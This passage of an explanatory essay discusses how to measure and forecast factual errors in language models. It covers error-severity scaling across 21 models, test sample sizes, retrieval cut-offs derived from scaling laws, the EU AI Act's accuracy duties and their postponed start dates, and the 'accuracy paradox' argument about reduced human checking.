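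N(M ≥ m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, and b measures how quickly errors become rarer as severity increases. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate, 58.6%, but b was 0.66 for DeepSeek and 1.12 for Ministral. If each model made 1,000 errors rated 2 or higher and the formula held exactly, about 220 of DeepSeek's and 75 of Ministral's would be rated 3 or higher.

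Of the 210 possible pairs of models, 31 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different values of b. Wang's headline figure of 85 pairs comes from human ratings, which covered only 15 of the models (105 possible pairs), so the lower count of 31 is safer.

Even that count ranged from 7 to 58 when Wang combined the two judges' ratings in other ways, and the judges often disagreed. Several checks that Wang had specified in advance failed, including one in which a coarser scale changed the ranking of the models considerably. Because b describes only how the number of errors falls as severity rises above a certain point, a low b doesn't mean that a model makes a greater total number of severe errors. Across the 21 models, b was almost unrelated to the share of errors that were severe.

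The scale measures how far a reply departs from the truth, not how much harm it does. A dose that is wrong by a factor of ten might get a moderate rating, while an invented court ruling in a pub quiz would get the maximum. *ERRORQUAKE* therefore suggests that models with the same error rate can fail in different ways, but the hospital can't use it to determine which model is safer.

In one of the failed checks, Wang tried to use each model's errors on easy questions to predict how many severe errors it would make on hard ones. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for only four of the 21 models, and too low for the other 17. Developers who lack the resources to test for rare, serious errors might estimate their number from common, minor ones, which in this experiment would have led to overconfidence.

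The hospital can instead test for serious errors separately. If it defines a serious error as one that could injure a patient, and wants fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers to contain one, it needs to check about 30,000 answers and find no serious errors, regardless of the rate of minor ones.

### What a reliability engineer can do with a scaling law

A forecast that is too imprecise to certify a model can still help to plan the tests. In an earlier example, a company's customers ask common questions 90% of the time and obscure ones 10% of the time. Based on a scaling law and results from earlier models, the company expects error rates of about 1% on common questions and 30% on obscure ones. If it draws test questions in the same proportions as its traffic, only a tenth will be obscure, although obscure questions account for most of the errors and uncertainty. If it instead raises their share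 to about a third and reweights the results to match its traffic, it can estimate its overall error rate just as precisely with 39% fewer graded answers.

A forecast used this way can be wrong without invalidating the measured error rate. If the obscure questions turn out to have an error rate of 10%, the company has only spent its budget less efficiently than it could have. If the forecast replaced the test, the same mistake would make the claimed error rate wrong.

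A forecast can also help engineers find faults. If a model's measured recall falls far below the forecast, as it did for GPT-OSS 120B, they have reason to check the training data, the prompt and the grader before release. Statisticians can also combine the forecast with the test results. If past forecasts had been accurate enough for the latest one to count as 1,000 error-free answers, the hospital would need only 2,000 more to complete its test. Only a record of successful forecasts can justify counting a forecast this way, and a formula with a spread of 0.20 is far too imprecise to count as 1,000 answers.

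Perhaps the most practical use of Smith and colleagues' formula is deciding when a model should look something up. Setting the predicted quality to 0.5 gives the number of works a topic needs before a model of a given size is likely to recall it moderately well.

| Model size | Works on the topic for a predicted quality of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 240 million |
| 70 billion parameters | 220,000 |
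| 405 billion parameters | 780 |

No topic in the study has close to 240 million works, so an 8-billion-parameter model should look up references on every topic. For the largest model, an operator could require a search on any topic with fewer than about 800 works. This cut-off is rough, because changing the size coefficient by one standard error changes it by a factor of about three. But an unnecessary search does little harm, so the operator can set the cut-off much higher to be safe.

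Retrieval then needs tests of its own, because the scaling law doesn't apply to errors in the search or the documents.

### Accuracy as a legal duty

Lawmakers have begun to require some of this. *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems that achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The Act doesn't set a figure. According to *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art.

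These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed the duties, partly because the technical standards meant to explain how to comply were late. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

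Until more of them appear, a developer has considerable freedom to choose what to declare. Declaring accuracy alone, for example, would favour models that guess. The duty to declare accuracy matches the evidence corner of the reliability triangle, and "intended purpose" covers part of the envelope, but the article doesn't define a factual failure. The requirement of consistent performance suggests that testing before launch won't be enough for a system that keeps changing. The article doesn't cover chatbots that aren't high-risk.

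In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) object to making accuracy so central. They describe an "accuracy paradox", in which a system that is right more often seems more authoritative, so people question it less and the remaining errors do more damage. For example, if a model is wrong 10% of the time and wary readers catch four out of five errors, they believe false answers 2% of the time. If a better model is wrong 2% of the time but its readers have stopped checking, they still believe false answers 2% of the time.

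The example shows that the paradox is possible, but how often it happens depends on how much less people check as models improve. Li and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't measure this. They say explicitly that they don't oppose better accuracy, and their objection is strongest where a system's safety depends on human review. A company that cites its reviewers in a reliability claim should measure how many errors they catch with the current model, and measure again when the model improves, because a reviewer who sees one error a month may not check as carefully as one who sees ten a day.
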